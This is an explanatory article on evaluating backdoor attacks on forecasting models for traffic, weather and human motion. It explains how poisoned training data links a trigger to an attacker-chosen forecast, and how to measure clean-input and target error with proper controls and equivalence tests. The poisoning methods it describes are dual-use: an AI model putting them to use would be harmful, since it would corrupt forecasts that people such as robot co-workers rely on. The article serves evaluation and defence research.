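# Evaluating backdoor attacks on forecasting models: clean-input error, attacker-target error and the prediction horizon

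## What a backdoored forecasting model does and the two criteria used to judge it

A forecasting model takes a record of the recent past and predicts what comes next. Engineers build such models for road traffic, electricity demand, weather and the movements of people who work beside robots. A backdoor attack tampers with the model while it is being built, usually through its training data. On ordinary inputs, the attacked model forecasts about as well as it would have without the attack. When the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, the model predicts a future that the attacker chose beforehand, called the target.

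Security researchers first studied backdoors in programs that classify images or text. *BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to forecasts of many related series at once, such as readings from a network of road sensors, and *BadHMP* (Xu, Wang and Chang, 2024) extended it to forecasts of human motion. An evaluation has to measure both behaviours of the attacked model, and it cannot just count right and wrong answers because a forecast is a long list of continuous numbers.

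### What goes in and what comes out

Motion capture records a person as a skeleton of joints, with three coordinates for each joint. Xu and colleagues use 22 joints from Human3.6M, a large collection of recorded actions such as walking, eating and phoning, at 25 frames per second. Their models take in 50 frames (two seconds of movement) and predict the next 25 (one second). Each input therefore contains 50 × 22 × 3 = 3,300 numbers, and each output contains 1,650.

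The attacks target two existing networks, from *Learning Trajectory Dependencies for Human Motion Prediction* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2019) and *History Repeats Itself* (Mao, Liu and Salzmann, 2020). Both networks encode each joint's path over time as a sum of waves and predict how that sum continues. Either can work with joint angles or 3D positions, but only positions give an error in millimetres.

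Traffic forecasting has the same form. PEMS03, a standard traffic-flow dataset, holds readings from 358 road sensors (Obioma, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *The Target Betrays the Trigger*). In the usual short-term setting, a model takes the last 12 readings from each sensor and predicts the next 12, so its input and output each contain 4,296 numbers.

The training examples come from a window that slides along one long recording one step at a time, so the future in one example becomes history in later ones. Obioma and colleagues calculate that if an attacker alters k consecutive steps, the alteration enters L + H + k − 1 training windows, where L is the length of the history and H the length of the forecast. In the standard traffic attack, L and H are both 12 and k is 11, so a single alteration reaches 34 windows, many of which contain only part of it. An injection ratio of 3% of the time steps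 can therefore affect far more than 3% of the training examples.

### How altered examples tie a trigger to a target

Training adjusts a model until its forecasts are close, on average, to the futures in the training data. The attacker takes some of those examples, inserts the trigger into the history and replaces the future with the target. A model trained on the resulting data learns ordinary forecasting from the unaltered examples and a false connection between trigger and target from the altered ones.

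In *BadHMP* the trigger is a particular pose or movement of the left arm, while the rest of the body moves as recorded. The target covers the whole skeleton, which either freezes or follows a path taken from another recording. Lin and colleagues alter 30% of the sensors. On those sensors, the trigger occupies four time steps and the target occupies the next seven.

Both targets depend on the input, so an evaluator has to compute the target separately for each test input. The frozen skeleton repeats the last frame of the input, and the traffic pattern starts from the reading just before the trigger. If the pattern adds 0, 10 and 20 vehicles, the target is 200, 210 and 220 after a reading of 200, and 80, 90 and 100 after a reading of 80.

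What the model learns from this has an exact answer in an idealised case. Suppose training minimises squared error, which drives a forecast towards the average of the futures that follow a given history. Write $\tilde h$ for a history that ends with a trigger, $Y_0$ for its natural future, $\Delta$ for the change the attacker made to that future, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average. Obioma and colleagues prove that the best possible forecaster $f^*$ then satisfies

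$$f^*(\tilde h)=\mathbb{E}[Y_0\mid\tilde h]+\mathbb{E}[\Delta\mid\tilde h].$$

When the trigger is present, the forecast differs from the natural continuation by the average change the attacker made to the futures that follow such histories in the training data. If traffic would naturally have been 200 vehicles and the altered futures are 60 higher on average, the model predicts 260. Differences between individual altered examples average out. A model trained on absolute error predicts the median rather than the mean, so the size of the shift can differ, but there must still be a shift. Real networks trained on limited data learn only part of this shift, and how much they learn has to be measured.

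Most of this literature assumes an attacker who controls only data. Xu and colleagues assume a malicious supplier of training data who can alter a stated share of the examples (10% by default) but knows nothing about the network, the loss or the optimiser and cannot touch the finished model. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same assumption for traffic and weather. Obioma and colleagues go slightly further and let the attacker train a stand-in model of the same family as the victim's. The attacker must also be able to place the trigger in the input once the model is in use. Lin and colleagues add that a trigger for a live data feed can draw only on readings that already exist, so a test that builds triggers from later readings would measure an attack that nobody could carry out.

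In *BadTime*, Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) assume a stronger attacker. The victim sends its data to an outside training service run by the attacker, who can change the training procedure as well as the data, but not the network's architecture. The attacker can therefore set separate weights on forecasting well and on hitting the target, which someone who only supplies data cannot do. Because of this difference, equal scores under the two assumptions are not equivalent results, and an evaluation should state which attacker it assumes before it reports any error.

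### Why there is no wrong label to count

A classifier picks one answer from a fixed list. A backdoor attack on it usually adds a trigger to some training inputs and changes their labels to a target class. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that get the correct label, and the attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that get the target label. If 940 of 1,000 clean images get the correct label and 970 of 1,000 triggered images get the target label, clean accuracy is 94% and the attack success rate is 97%, and anyone who repeats the count will get the same result.

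That count works because a classifier's final step turns continuous scores into a single label by choosing the highest-scoring class. In *TimeGuard*, Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe the lack of this step as a basic difference between forecasting and classification. A forecast of 1,650 coordinates will practically never match the attacker's target or the true future exactly, so every model would score zero on both criteria if exact agreement were the test. Even the model that Xu and colleagues trained on clean data misplaces the joints by 12.4 mm on average when predicting only 80 milliseconds ahead.

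A triggered forecast can also move only part of the way to the attacker's target. Suppose the true reading will be 100 vehicles, the target is 160 and the model predicts 135. Obioma and colleagues count a hit whenever the forecast is closer to the target than to the truth, so 135 passes, as do 131 and 159. The evaluator chooses where to draw the line between hit and miss, whereas a class label comes with the task. The distance between the forecast and the target is a more basic measurement.

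### Two ways to measure the distance

Papers on sensor data mostly use the mean absolute error (MAE). It takes the difference between each predicted value $\hat y_i$ and its reference value $y_i$, drops the sign and averages over all $n$ values:

$$\mathrm{MAE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\hat y_i-y_i\right|.$$

Suppose a sensor counts 100, 110, 120 and 130 vehicles after the model predicted 104, 107, 120 and 139. The absolute errors are 4, 3, 0 and 9, so the MAE is 16 / 4 = 4 vehicles. If the data are kept in their original units, the MAE is in those units too, and its size means little without knowledge of the series. Obioma and colleagues report a distance to the target of 3.9 on weather data and 168 on electricity data for the same attack, although by their count it succeeded almost every time on both.

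For skeletons, the usual measure is the mean per-joint position error, which is the straight-line distance between each predicted joint and its reference position, averaged over joints and frames. If the model misplaces one joint by 3, 4 and 0 mm along the three axes, the distance is √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5 mm. If it misplaces a second joint by 2, 6 and 9 mm, the distance is √(4 + 36 + 81) = 11 mm. The mean per-joint position error is then (5 + 11) / 2 = 8 mm. The MAE over the same six coordinates is 24 / 6 = 4 mm, so the two measures are not interchangeable even when both are in millimetres.

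The formula printed in *BadHMP* needs a correction here. In slightly simpler notation, Xu and colleagues define the joint error as

$$\mathcal{L}_m=\frac{1}{KT}\sum_{j,n}\left\|\hat p_{j,n}-p_{j,n}\right\|^2,$$

with $K$ joints, $T$ predicted frames, and $\hat p_{j,n}$ and $p_{j,n}$ for the predicted and the reference position of joint $j$ in frame $n$. They call it the mean per-joint position error in millimetres. The norm in the formula is squared. A squared distance would come out in square millimetres, and the example above would give (25 + 121) / 2 = 73 where the ordinary measure gives 8. The name and the unit both point to the plain distance. The raised 2 is probably a slip for the lowered 2 that marks a Euclidean norm. Anyone who repeats the experiment should use the unsquared distance, and should check the evaluation code if it is available, because numbers computed from the formula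 as printed would not be comparable with the published ones.

### Fidelity and effectiveness

With a distance in hand, Xu and colleagues state two criteria. Fidelity asks whether the victim model, the one trained on poisoned data, still behaves like a benign model on clean inputs. They measure it through the clean data error,

$$\mathrm{CDE}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}\left[\mathcal{L}_m(f(h),\,y)\right],$$

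which is the average distance between the forecast and the true future over the clean test set. The model $f$ receives the history $h$, the first 50 frames of a sequence, and the 25 frames that really followed, $y$, serve as the reference. Fidelity holds when

$$\left|\mathrm{CDE}(f_{\theta'})-\mathrm{CDE}(f_{\theta})\right|\le\varepsilon,$$

where $f_{\theta'}$ is the victim model, $f_\theta$ the benign model and $\varepsilon$ a small positive threshold. On Human3.6M, 80 milliseconds ahead, the benign model has a CDE of 12.4 mm and the victim model 12.1 mm. The difference is 0.3 mm, so the condition holds for any ε of at least 0.3.

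This definition needs the benign model. Lin and colleagues describe the attacker as aiming to predict the true future on clean inputs, but no forecaster, attacked or not, can do this exactly. Comparing the attacked model with a benign one separates the harm done by the poison from the ordinary difficulty of forecasting.

The condition is symmetric, so a victim model that forecasts clean inputs much better than the benign one would also fail it. It compares the two models' average errors rather than their forecasts, so equal clean error is necessary but not sufficient to show that the models behave the same way on clean inputs. For example, if the benign model always places a hand 10 mm too far to the left and the victim model always places it 10 mm too far to the right, both have an error of 10 mm and the difference is zero, yet their forecasts are 20 mm apart.

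Effectiveness asks whether the trigger brings out the target. Its measure is the backdoor data error,

$$\mathrm{BDE}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{triggered}}\left[\mathcal{L}_m(f(\tilde h),\,\tilde y)\right].$$

The tilde marks sequences that the attacker has altered. The input contains the trigger, and the prediction is compared with the attacker's target, whereas CDE compares it with the true future. A low value means the attack works. At 80 milliseconds, the victim model's predictions are on average 3.1 mm from the target, compared with 37.1 mm for the benign model given the same triggered inputs.

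Xu and colleagues interpret a low BDE as a high success rate. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but an average alone guarantees little. Because errors can't be negative, a mean of 3.1 mm implies that at most one triggered forecast in ten misses the target by 31 mm or more. A tighter bound requires the individual errors.

Papers on other kinds of data use the same pair of measurements under other names.

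| Source | Clean-input error | Target error | What the target error covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | CDE | BDE | All joints |
| Lin and colleagues | MAE_C | MAE_A | Triggered forecast against the target pattern |
| Liu and colleagues | M_c | M_p^a | Only the variables and steps that carry the target |
| Xiang and colleagues | MAE_c | MAE_pa | Target variables over the whole forecast |
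| Nguyen and colleagues | MAE_C | MAE_P | Triggered forecast against the target pattern |
| Obioma and colleagues | Clean MAE | Attack MAE | Attacked sensors, over the target's steps |

The last column matters when the target fills only part of the forecast. In the standard traffic attack, the target occupies seven of twelve steps on 30% of the sensors, or about 17% of the predicted values, so an average over the whole forecast would mostly measure ordinary prediction. Liu and colleagues therefore report a separate error, M_p^c, for the variables and steps outside the target, and Xiang and colleagues report MAE_pn for the variables the attacker did not aim at. MAE_pa still includes some ordinary prediction. In the default setting of *BadTime*, the target pattern takes up the first 52 of 96 steps and the reference for the other 44 is the true future, so nearly half of the steps in that average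 measure normal forecasting on a triggered input.

Attackers and defenders both want a low clean-input error, but attackers want a low target error and defenders want a high one. Nguyen et al. and Obioma et al. both propose defences, so they mark higher target errors as better.

Xu and colleagues name a third aim, stealthiness, which means that the poisoned sequences should appear smooth and natural when a person or an automatic check inspects the training set. Neither CDE nor BDE measures this, so a model can score well on both after training on data that would fail any such inspection. Liu and colleagues also use "stealthiness" for a low M_p^c, which is a property of the model's forecasts, not its training data.

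## Setting up the comparison: models, test inputs and controls

A victim model's errors are hard to interpret without a benign model's errors on the same inputs, so an evaluator trains both models and runs each on a clean and a triggered version of every test input. This gives four errors, one for each combination of model and input version.

### Training the two models

The two models should differ only in their training data, so their architecture, loss, optimiser, training time and rule for choosing the final version must all match. Xu and colleagues train both models for 50 epochs (passes through the training set) in batches of 256 examples. They train the benign model on the clean training set and the victim model on a copy in which altered examples replace 10% of the originals. Obioma and colleagues score every model after its hundredth epoch, so that nobody can choose a flattering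 intermediate version of only one model.

Replacing training examples with poisoned ones also leaves the victim model with 10% fewer ordinary examples, so a rise in its clean-input error could come from the poison or from the lost data. A third model, trained on the remaining 90% without any poison, would separate the two effects. The loss of data probably matters little at a 10% injection ratio, but it matters more as the ratio grows.

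Two benign models trained on identical data also differ slightly by chance, because their starting values and the order of their examples differ. Repeating the training with several random seeds measures these differences, and a gap between benign and victim models counts as harm only if it exceeds them. Lin and colleagues average three runs, as do Liu and colleagues. Obioma and colleagues use three seeds, report the spread for their main results, and compare clean errors between models that share a seed. Xu and colleagues report one value per table cell with no spread, so their small gaps are hard to interpret.

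Xiang and colleagues assume that the attacker runs the training service, which makes matched training impossible. The sensible benign model in this case is the one an honest service would have delivered, with the same architecture, clean data and ordinary training. The comparison then measures the combined effect of everything the attacker did.

### Preparing paired test inputs

For each test sequence, the evaluator keeps the recorded history and the true future, then applies the attacker's alteration to get a triggered history and its target. Because both histories come from the same recording, the clean and triggered test sets contain the same people, actions and times of day. The evaluator can also subtract errors sequence by sequence to find cases that can't be seen in the difference between two averages.

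Xu and colleagues test on 3,840 sequences, 256 chosen at random for each of 15 actions, all from one actor whose recordings are not in the training set. The triggered test set includes an altered version of every sequence, whereas in the training set the attacker altered only the examples whose smoothness and bone lengths the alteration disturbed least. The test therefore includes movements that suit the trigger badly, which puts the attack at a disadvantage and makes a good result more convincing. However, 3,840 sequences from one person carry much less information than the same number from different people.

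Some attacks involve random choices, which the evaluator should make once and reuse for every method. In the attack of Liu and colleagues, the target can start at different points in the forecast on different sensors. They draw these positions at random once per test window and use the same ones for every method they compare. A fresh draw for each method could give some methods easier positions than others.

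How the test set is built can change an attack's score substantially. Lin and colleagues report a target error of 17.52 vehicles for their attack on PEMS03, averaged over three architectures. Liu and colleagues reran that attack on the same dataset and architectures and got 22.04. The target always starts right after the trigger in the original test, but its position varies in the rerun, where the error covers only the values that carry the target. A third attack with an error of 20 would rank below the original result but above the rerun, so a ranking is only valid when all methods are evaluated on the same test set.

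### The four cells

The averages that Xu and colleagues report for predictions 1000 milliseconds ahead on Human3.6M show how to read the result. The architecture, which they call LTD, comes from *Learning Trajectory Dependencies for Human Motion Prediction*.

| Model | Clean inputs, error against the true future | Triggered inputs, error against the target |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 118.3 mm | 168.5 mm |
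| Victim | 121.1 mm | 7.1 mm |

Both criteria compare the two models within one column. The left column gives fidelity: on the same clean inputs, with the same true futures as reference, the victim model's error is 2.8 mm higher, or 2.4%. The right column gives effectiveness. On the same triggered inputs and with the same targets, the victim model's error is 161.4 mm lower, a reduction of 96%. In each case the inputs and the reference stay fixed and only the model changes, so the difference must come from what happened in training. (Xu and colleagues also give results for three shorter horizons.)

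The benign model's 168.5 mm error measures how far the attacker's target future lies from what a model without a backdoor predicts for the same input. If that error had been 10 mm, the victim's 7.1 mm would have shown almost nothing, because the target would have been close to the ordinary forecast anyway.

Lin and colleagues give the same reason when they choose which moments in a traffic series to poison. They note that a forecast can be close to the target even when the attack has failed, if the target resembles the true future. In that preliminary experiment, they run a clean-trained model on the poisoned inputs and subtract its error from the attacked model's error, which is the comparison in the right-hand column.

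### Why the victim's two errors are not comparable with each other

Xu and colleagues also compare the cells in the bottom row. The victim model's target error is far below its clean-input error, here 7.1 mm against 121.1 mm, and they treat this gap as evidence of an effective attack in every case they test. The attack may well be effective, but this comparison is poor evidence for it because the two errors are measured against different reference futures, one of which is much easier to predict.

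A victim model that has learned the attacker's rule should have a much lower error on the attacker's target than on real movement, because the target can be computed exactly from the last input frame. When the target is a frozen skeleton, a program that copies that frame 25 times has zero error. When it is a moving skeleton, the attacker adds a fixed set of displacements to the last frame, and a program that stores those displacements also has zero error. Real movement is less predictable, since a person who has been walking for two seconds may turn, slow down or stop, and it is often impossible to tell which from the input frames.

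A benign model can also have a target error far below its clean-input error. Suppose a hand is equally likely to move 100 mm to the left or 100 mm to the right, and the model minimises squared error. Its best forecast is the midpoint, which means no movement. The error is then 100 mm against the true future, whichever way the hand moves, and zero against a frozen target.

The bottom-row comparison can also make a successful attack look like a failure. On four of the five datasets of Lin and colleagues, the attacked models have a higher target error than clean-input error (26.17 against 22.60 vehicles on PEMS04, for example), so the comparison would count the attack as a failure. Whether it did fail depends on how close a benign model comes to the same target on the same triggered inputs, which the clean-input error doesn't measure.

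### What a single source sample can prove

Xu and colleagues use the same recording, which they call the source sample, for all poisoned training and test data. They take the trigger from its left arm and, when the target is a moving skeleton, the displacements from its later frames.

Reusing the trigger at test time is legitimate in itself, because a real attacker would do the same. The test also measures generalisation, since the trigger has to work on an unfamiliar actor who is walking, eating or phoning while the left arm follows the borrowed movement. The average error of 7.1 mm is good evidence that the model detects this arm movement across different bodies and actions.

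Responding to the trigger is much simpler than making a normal forecast, because the correct answer relative to the last input frame is always the same 1,650 displacements, or 1,650 zeros if the skeleton freezes. One training example in ten contains that answer. The low target error therefore proves that the model learned one movement and one response to it. It doesn't show that a different source sample would work equally well, because the experiment tested only one of the movements an attacker could have chosen.

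The triggers in the test are also exact, because a computer copies the arm's position relative to the shoulder into every test sequence, after adjusting for bone length. Xu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could activate the rigid version just by holding the left arm in the chosen pose for the two seconds of input. A real person would miss that pose by some centimetres and sway a little, and the reported tests do not measure how far the arm can deviate and still activate the backdoor.

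Another problem is that Xu and colleagues pick the source sample at random from the clean test set. An altered piece of test data therefore enters the training data, thousands of times if the training set is large, which breaks the usual separation between the two. This also gives the attacker test data that a supplier of training data would not normally have, although an attacker could easily record a substitute.

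The effect on the reported averages is probably small. With the moving version of the trigger, grafting the source sample's arm onto the source sample itself changes nothing, so this clean sequence already contains the trigger. If the target is a frozen skeleton, the victim model should predict one here and make a large error on a clean input. If the target uses the source sample's own displacements, it matches the true future, so the model's error should be unusually low. Even an extra error of 300 mm on one of 3,840 sequences would change the overall average by less than 0.1 mm. It would add 1.2 mm to the average for a single action, which covers 256 sequences, and that is not negligible compared with a gap of 2.8 mm. Taking the source sample from a recording that belongs to neither set would avoid the problem.

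### A baseline that uses different inputs

A row labelled "Clean" can refer to a clean-trained model, clean inputs or both. In the main results of Lin and colleagues, it means both. They state that only this row's target error comes from inputs without triggers. For PEMS03, that error is 35.62 vehicles, and the attacked models reach 17.52, which they report as a 50.8% decrease.

Two things change between those figures, the model and the input. Write $d(f,h,y)$ for the average distance between the forecast that model $f$ makes from history $h$ and a reference future $y$. As before, $f_\theta$ is the benign model, $f_{\theta'}$ the victim model, and the tilde marks a triggered history or a target. The reported drop then splits into two parts:

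$$d(f_\theta,h,\tilde y)-d(f_{\theta'},\tilde h,\tilde y)=\underbrace{\big[d(f_\theta,h,\tilde y)-d(f_\theta,\tilde h,\tilde y)\big]}_{\text{effect of the trigger on a benign model}}+\underbrace{\big[d(f_\theta,\tilde h,\tilde y)-d(f_{\theta'},\tilde h,\tilde y)\big]}_{\text{effect of the poisoning}}.$$

Only the second part measures effectiveness. Calculating it requires $d(f_\theta,\tilde h,\tilde y)$, the benign model's error on triggered inputs, which the main results omit. If that error were 30 vehicles, poisoning would account for 12.5 of the 18.1 vehicles and the proper reduction would be 42%. If it were 40, the trigger would push a benign model away from the target and the proper reduction would be 56%. The published 50.8% could therefore be too high or too low. The same problem affects the reductions for the other four datasets, which range from 44% to 84%.

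A trigger can move forecasts toward the attacker's target even when the model has not been poisoned. Obioma and colleagues later ran clean-trained models on triggered inputs and counted how often the forecast was closer to the target than to the truth. With the triggers of Lin and colleagues, this happened in 23.0% of cases, twice as often as for the same models without the trigger. Poisoned models reached 79.5%, so most of that attack's success comes from poisoning. With the triggers of Liu and colleagues, clean-trained models reached 48.9% and poisoned models only 54.0%, so reporting only the rate for poisoned models would greatly exaggerate the effect of poisoning.

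A trigger can change a benign model's forecast because, as Obioma and colleagues put it, the trigger may alter the natural continuation of a clean series. For example, four rising readings at the end of a history make a further rise more plausible, even if an attacker inserted them. The problem is most obvious in a comparison method that both Lin and colleagues and Liu and colleagues call "Manhattan". It searches the training data for a stretch that resembles the target and uses the readings just before it as the trigger. Such readings naturally precede something like the target, so they should also move a good benign model's forecast towards the target. In the tests of Liu and colleagues on PEMS03, this method has a target error of 18.61 vehicles, against 22.04 for the attack of Lin and colleagues. The main results of Liu and colleagues include no clean-trained model, so they do not show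 how much ordinary forecasting contributed to Manhattan's result, and they give no direct measure of fidelity.

### Further controls

The four cells show whether training on poisoned data changed the response to triggered inputs, but not which feature of the poison or the input caused the change. Each control below addresses one alternative explanation.

| Control | What the evaluator runs | Explanation it can rule out |
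|---|---|---|
| Trigger removed | The victim model on clean inputs, with the target as reference | The model predicts the target with or without the trigger |
| Different trigger at test time | The victim model on inputs with another disturbance of similar size | Any unusual input brings out the target |
| Random trigger throughout | A second victim model, with a random trigger in both training and testing | An arbitrary trigger would work as well as the designed one |
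| Trigger missing from the poison | A victim model that learns from altered futures alone, then receives triggered inputs | The response does not depend on seeing the trigger in training |
| Unseen source samples | The whole experiment again with new recordings | The result depends on one convenient movement |

Removing the trigger takes the least compute of these controls because it needs no further training. Obioma and colleagues include it in their main measure by subtracting the no-trigger rate from the attack success rate.

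A random-trigger control isolates the effect of trigger design only if nothing else changes. On PEMS03, Lin and colleagues report a target error of 21.99 vehicles for random triggers and 17.52 for designed ones, a difference of 20%. Both models receive triggered inputs, so this comparison avoids the problem with the "Clean" row. However, their random version also poisons randomly chosen moments, while the full attack poisons the moments that a clean-trained model forecasts worst, so the 20% reflects both trigger design and timing. Liu and colleagues keep the choice of moments the same and replace only the trigger. Their random version has a target error of 23.26 vehicles on PEMS03, and the two versions of their own attack have errors of 19.72 and 17.21, so designed triggers do seem to reduce target error, by 15% to 26%.

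Obioma and colleagues found that a victim model can respond strongly to a trigger that was absent from its training data. They tested the attack of Lin and colleagues on PEMS03 and measured the implanted effect, which is the attack success rate minus the no-trigger rate. The effect was 0.806 with the complete poison, 0.745 when the training data had altered futures but no triggers, and 0.023 when it had triggers but natural futures.

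One possible cause is the sliding window. Some training histories end partway through a target, so they show a sudden movement on all attacked sensors at once. The model learns to continue that movement. A trigger at test time is also a sudden joint movement, so it may set off the same continuation. When Obioma and colleagues planted the full poison at different times on different sensors, the effect dropped to 0.083, which fits this explanation without proving it. Either way, a high success rate on this dataset is weak evidence that the model learned the attacker's particular trigger.

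The evaluator can use new source samples in two tests, which have opposite desired results. If the evaluator trains a new victim model for each of several sources, low target error across all of them supports a claim about the method in general, and the spread shows how much the error depends on the choice of movement. If the evaluator instead keeps the existing victim model and presents an arm movement from a new source, the error against the original target should stay close to the benign model's. If it falls towards 7 mm, the model is responding to any arm that doesn't match the rest of the body, and a person carrying a bag or wearing a sling might activate the backdoor by accident.

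## Measuring whether forecasts on clean inputs stay normal

Xu and colleagues never give a value for ε, the largest gap in clean-input error that their fidelity condition allows. They only describe the two models' errors as "very close". On Human3.6M, the gap at 1000 milliseconds is 2.8 mm, so the attack meets the condition if ε is 3 mm and fails it if ε is 2 mm. An evaluator could therefore get either result by choosing ε after seeing the errors.

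### Choosing the tolerance from the use of the forecast

A sensible ε is the smallest change in error that would matter to the people who rely on the forecast. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, calls this the smallest effect size of interest and recommends fixing it in advance. In a medical example from *Making 'null effects' informative*, patients with back pain mark its intensity on a 100 mm line. They start to say that they feel "slightly better" at a difference of 9 mm, so a treatment that moves the mark by less makes no difference they would notice.

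Forecasts usually feed a decision, and an evaluator can use that decision to set ε in the same way. Suppose a robot slows down when the model predicts that a worker's hand will come within 300 mm of its arm. The evaluator takes the benign model's forecasts for recorded sessions, adds errors that raise the average error by 1 mm, 2 mm and so on, and counts how often the robot would slow down too late. If the count stays acceptable up to 3 mm but not beyond, ε is 3 mm. The added errors should resemble those that real models make, because a forecast that is consistently 3 mm off affects the robot differently from one that jitters.

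If nobody knows how the forecast will be used, the evaluator has to choose a tolerance by convention and should say so. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a survey across 43 countries, does this well. It reports finding no substantive basis for a tolerance and adopts a conventional small effect instead. In forecasting, the usual figure seems to be 5%. Nguyen and colleagues advertise that their defence keeps clean-input error within 5%, and Obioma and colleagues apply the same limit when they tune rival defences, but neither group derives it from how the forecasts will be used.

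A percentage and a fixed distance can give very different tolerances. Five per cent of the benign motion model's error is 0.6 mm at 80 milliseconds and 5.9 mm at 1000 milliseconds. A fixed 3 mm would allow the error at 80 milliseconds to rise by a quarter, so ε needs a separate value for each horizon that matters to the user. Users can also check ε against the differences they already accept between models. For example, a user who would accept either of the two motion networks already accepts the 5.6 mm difference between their benign versions at 1000 milliseconds.

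The attacker also wants fidelity so that the person training the model doesn't notice anything wrong. That person usually has only the poisoned data, so they can't train a benign model for comparison and may miss even a large loss of accuracy. An ε based on what a trainer would notice could therefore be much larger than one based on what a user can tolerate, and the evaluator should state which basis they used.

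For a backdoor evaluation, the symmetric condition of Xu and colleagues is a better choice than a one-sided test, even though only a rise in error harms the user. Poisoned data should not normally improve a model, so a large fall in error suggests that something is wrong with the comparison. By contrast, *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited*, a replication of a brain-stimulation experiment, used a one-sided test because only negative effects were of interest.

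### Testing for equivalence

If an ordinary significance test finds no significant difference between the two models, the data are compatible with no difference, but they may be just as compatible with a large one, particularly when there are few runs and the errors vary a lot. Many researchers would still report this test here. Lakens describes treating "not significant" as "no effect" as a common mistake. In a backdoor evaluation, careless evaluators also benefit from this mistake, because training fewer models makes it easier to find no significant difference.

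An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the true difference is at least ε and requires evidence against that. Because the victim's error could be too high or too low, there are two one-sided tests, and the model must pass both. Write $\bar d$ for the average of the victim's error minus the benign model's error over $n$ seeds, and $s$ for the standard deviation of those differences. The test statistics are

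$$t_{\text{upper}}=\frac{\bar d-\varepsilon}{s/\sqrt n},\qquad t_{\text{lower}}=\frac{\bar d+\varepsilon}{s/\sqrt n}.$$

The models are equivalent at the 5% level if $t_{\text{upper}}$ is below $-t^*$ and $t_{\text{lower}}$ is above $t^*$, where $t^*$ is the 95th percentile of Student's t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −ε and ε.

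This invented example uses ε = 3 mm. Each row pairs a benign model with a victim model trained with the same seed. Errors are in millimetres.

| Seed | Benign model | Victim model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 118.0 | 119.5 | +1.5 |
| 2 | 120.1 | 122.4 | +2.3 |
| 3 | 116.9 | 116.5 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 119.2 | 121.9 | +2.7 |
| 5 | 117.3 | 119.2 | +1.9 |
| 6 | 118.5 | 120.1 | +1.6 |

If the evaluator had planned only the first three seeds, the average difference would be 1.1 mm. The ordinary t statistic would be 1.42, below the 4.30 needed for significance, but this would not show that the attack leaves clean forecasts unchanged. The 90% interval would run from −1.2 to 3.5 mm, so a loss of more than 3 mm would still be possible and the equivalence test would fail.

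With all six seeds, the average difference is 1.6 mm and its standard deviation is 1.08 mm. This gives $t_{\text{upper}}$ = −3.18 and $t_{\text{lower}}$ = 10.46, against a $t^*$ of 2.02, so the models are equivalent within 3 mm. The interval is now 0.7 to 2.5 mm. The ordinary test also finds a significant difference (t = 3.64, above the threshold of 2.57). The two results are compatible because the poison raises the error by an amount too small to matter for this use.

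The evaluator has to fix the number of seeds in advance, because adding runs until the test passes makes a false pass more likely. Pairing the runs by seed also matters, because two models with the same seed start from the same values, so some of the random variation in their errors cancels in the difference. If all twelve runs used different seeds, the same errors would give an interval of about −0.3 to 3.5 mm, and the test would fail.

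Varying the seed only captures the randomness of training. If all six victim models learn from one poisoned dataset, the result applies only to that dataset, and another random choice of altered examples might do more damage. It is better to draw new altered examples for each seed.

### How much training runs differ by chance

Xu and colleagues report no repeated runs, but their test of different injection ratios gives a rough estimate of how much results vary between runs. They trained five victim models on Human3.6M, altering between 2% and 15% of the training examples. From the lowest ratio to the highest, the clean-input errors at 1000 milliseconds are 115.4, 120.5, 116.7, 121.1 and 118.3 mm. The errors show no trend, and the benign model's 118.3 mm is in the middle. If the ratio has no effect, the five models amount to repeated runs with a standard deviation of 2.4 mm. The 2.8 mm gap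 in the main experiment is then about what two runs would differ by through chance, so it is not evidence of harm or of equivalence within 3 mm.

The variation between runs can also be used to decide how many models to train. Suppose single runs have a standard deviation of 2.4 mm and sharing seeds does not reduce the variation in the difference. With five benign and five victim models, the 90% interval would extend 2.9 mm on either side of the observed difference, so only a difference within 0.1 mm of zero would pass at ε = 3 mm. With ten of each, the interval would extend 1.9 mm, and observed differences of up to 1.1 mm would pass.

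For sensor data, an experiment by Obioma and colleagues happens to measure the scatter on its own. Their defence replaces suspicious training targets, and they also ran it on unpoisoned data to see how much harm false alarms would do. On PEMS04, another traffic dataset, it flagged nothing, so the training data should have stayed the same. The clean-input errors of six architectures still changed by −0.3% to +1.2%, presumably because of chance differences in training.

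Results on Weather, a set of 21 meteorological series, vary much more between seeds than results on traffic data. In one set of runs, Obioma and colleagues compared poisoned models with and without the defence, seed by seed, using FEDformer, a network that forecasts partly from the frequencies in a series. The standard deviation of the change in clean-input error was 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points on three traffic datasets and 15.7 points on Weather. With three seeds, the 90% interval for Weather extends more than 26 points on either side of the mean, which is too wide to establish a 5% tolerance.

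### When poisoned models forecast better than the benign one

Lin and colleagues say that their attacked models forecast about as well as clean-trained ones, or better, on some datasets. Their full results, which are averages over three seeds with no spread given, include some surprisingly large improvements. The table gives clean-input errors for three architectures, including TimesNet and Autoformer, which both use repeating cycles in a series. The last four columns are for models poisoned with different kinds of trigger. "Inverse" uses a model that forecasts backwards in time, and BACKTIME is Lin and colleagues' own attack.

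| Dataset and architecture | Benign | Random | Inverse | Manhattan | BACKTIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS04, TimesNet | 22.95 | 23.94 | 24.47 | 23.91 | 24.43 |
| PEMS04, FEDformer | 28.83 | 17.95 | 21.23 | 21.37 | 21.51 |
| PEMS04, Autoformer | 21.24 | 22.62 | 22.12 | 22.80 | 21.86 |
| Weather, TimesNet | 17.95 | 21.73 | 18.74 | 24.87 | 8.38 |
| Weather, FEDformer | 9.83 | 11.13 | 9.85 | 10.35 | 8.64 |
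| Weather, Autoformer | 10.47 | 10.73 | 12.42 | 11.41 | 8.28 |

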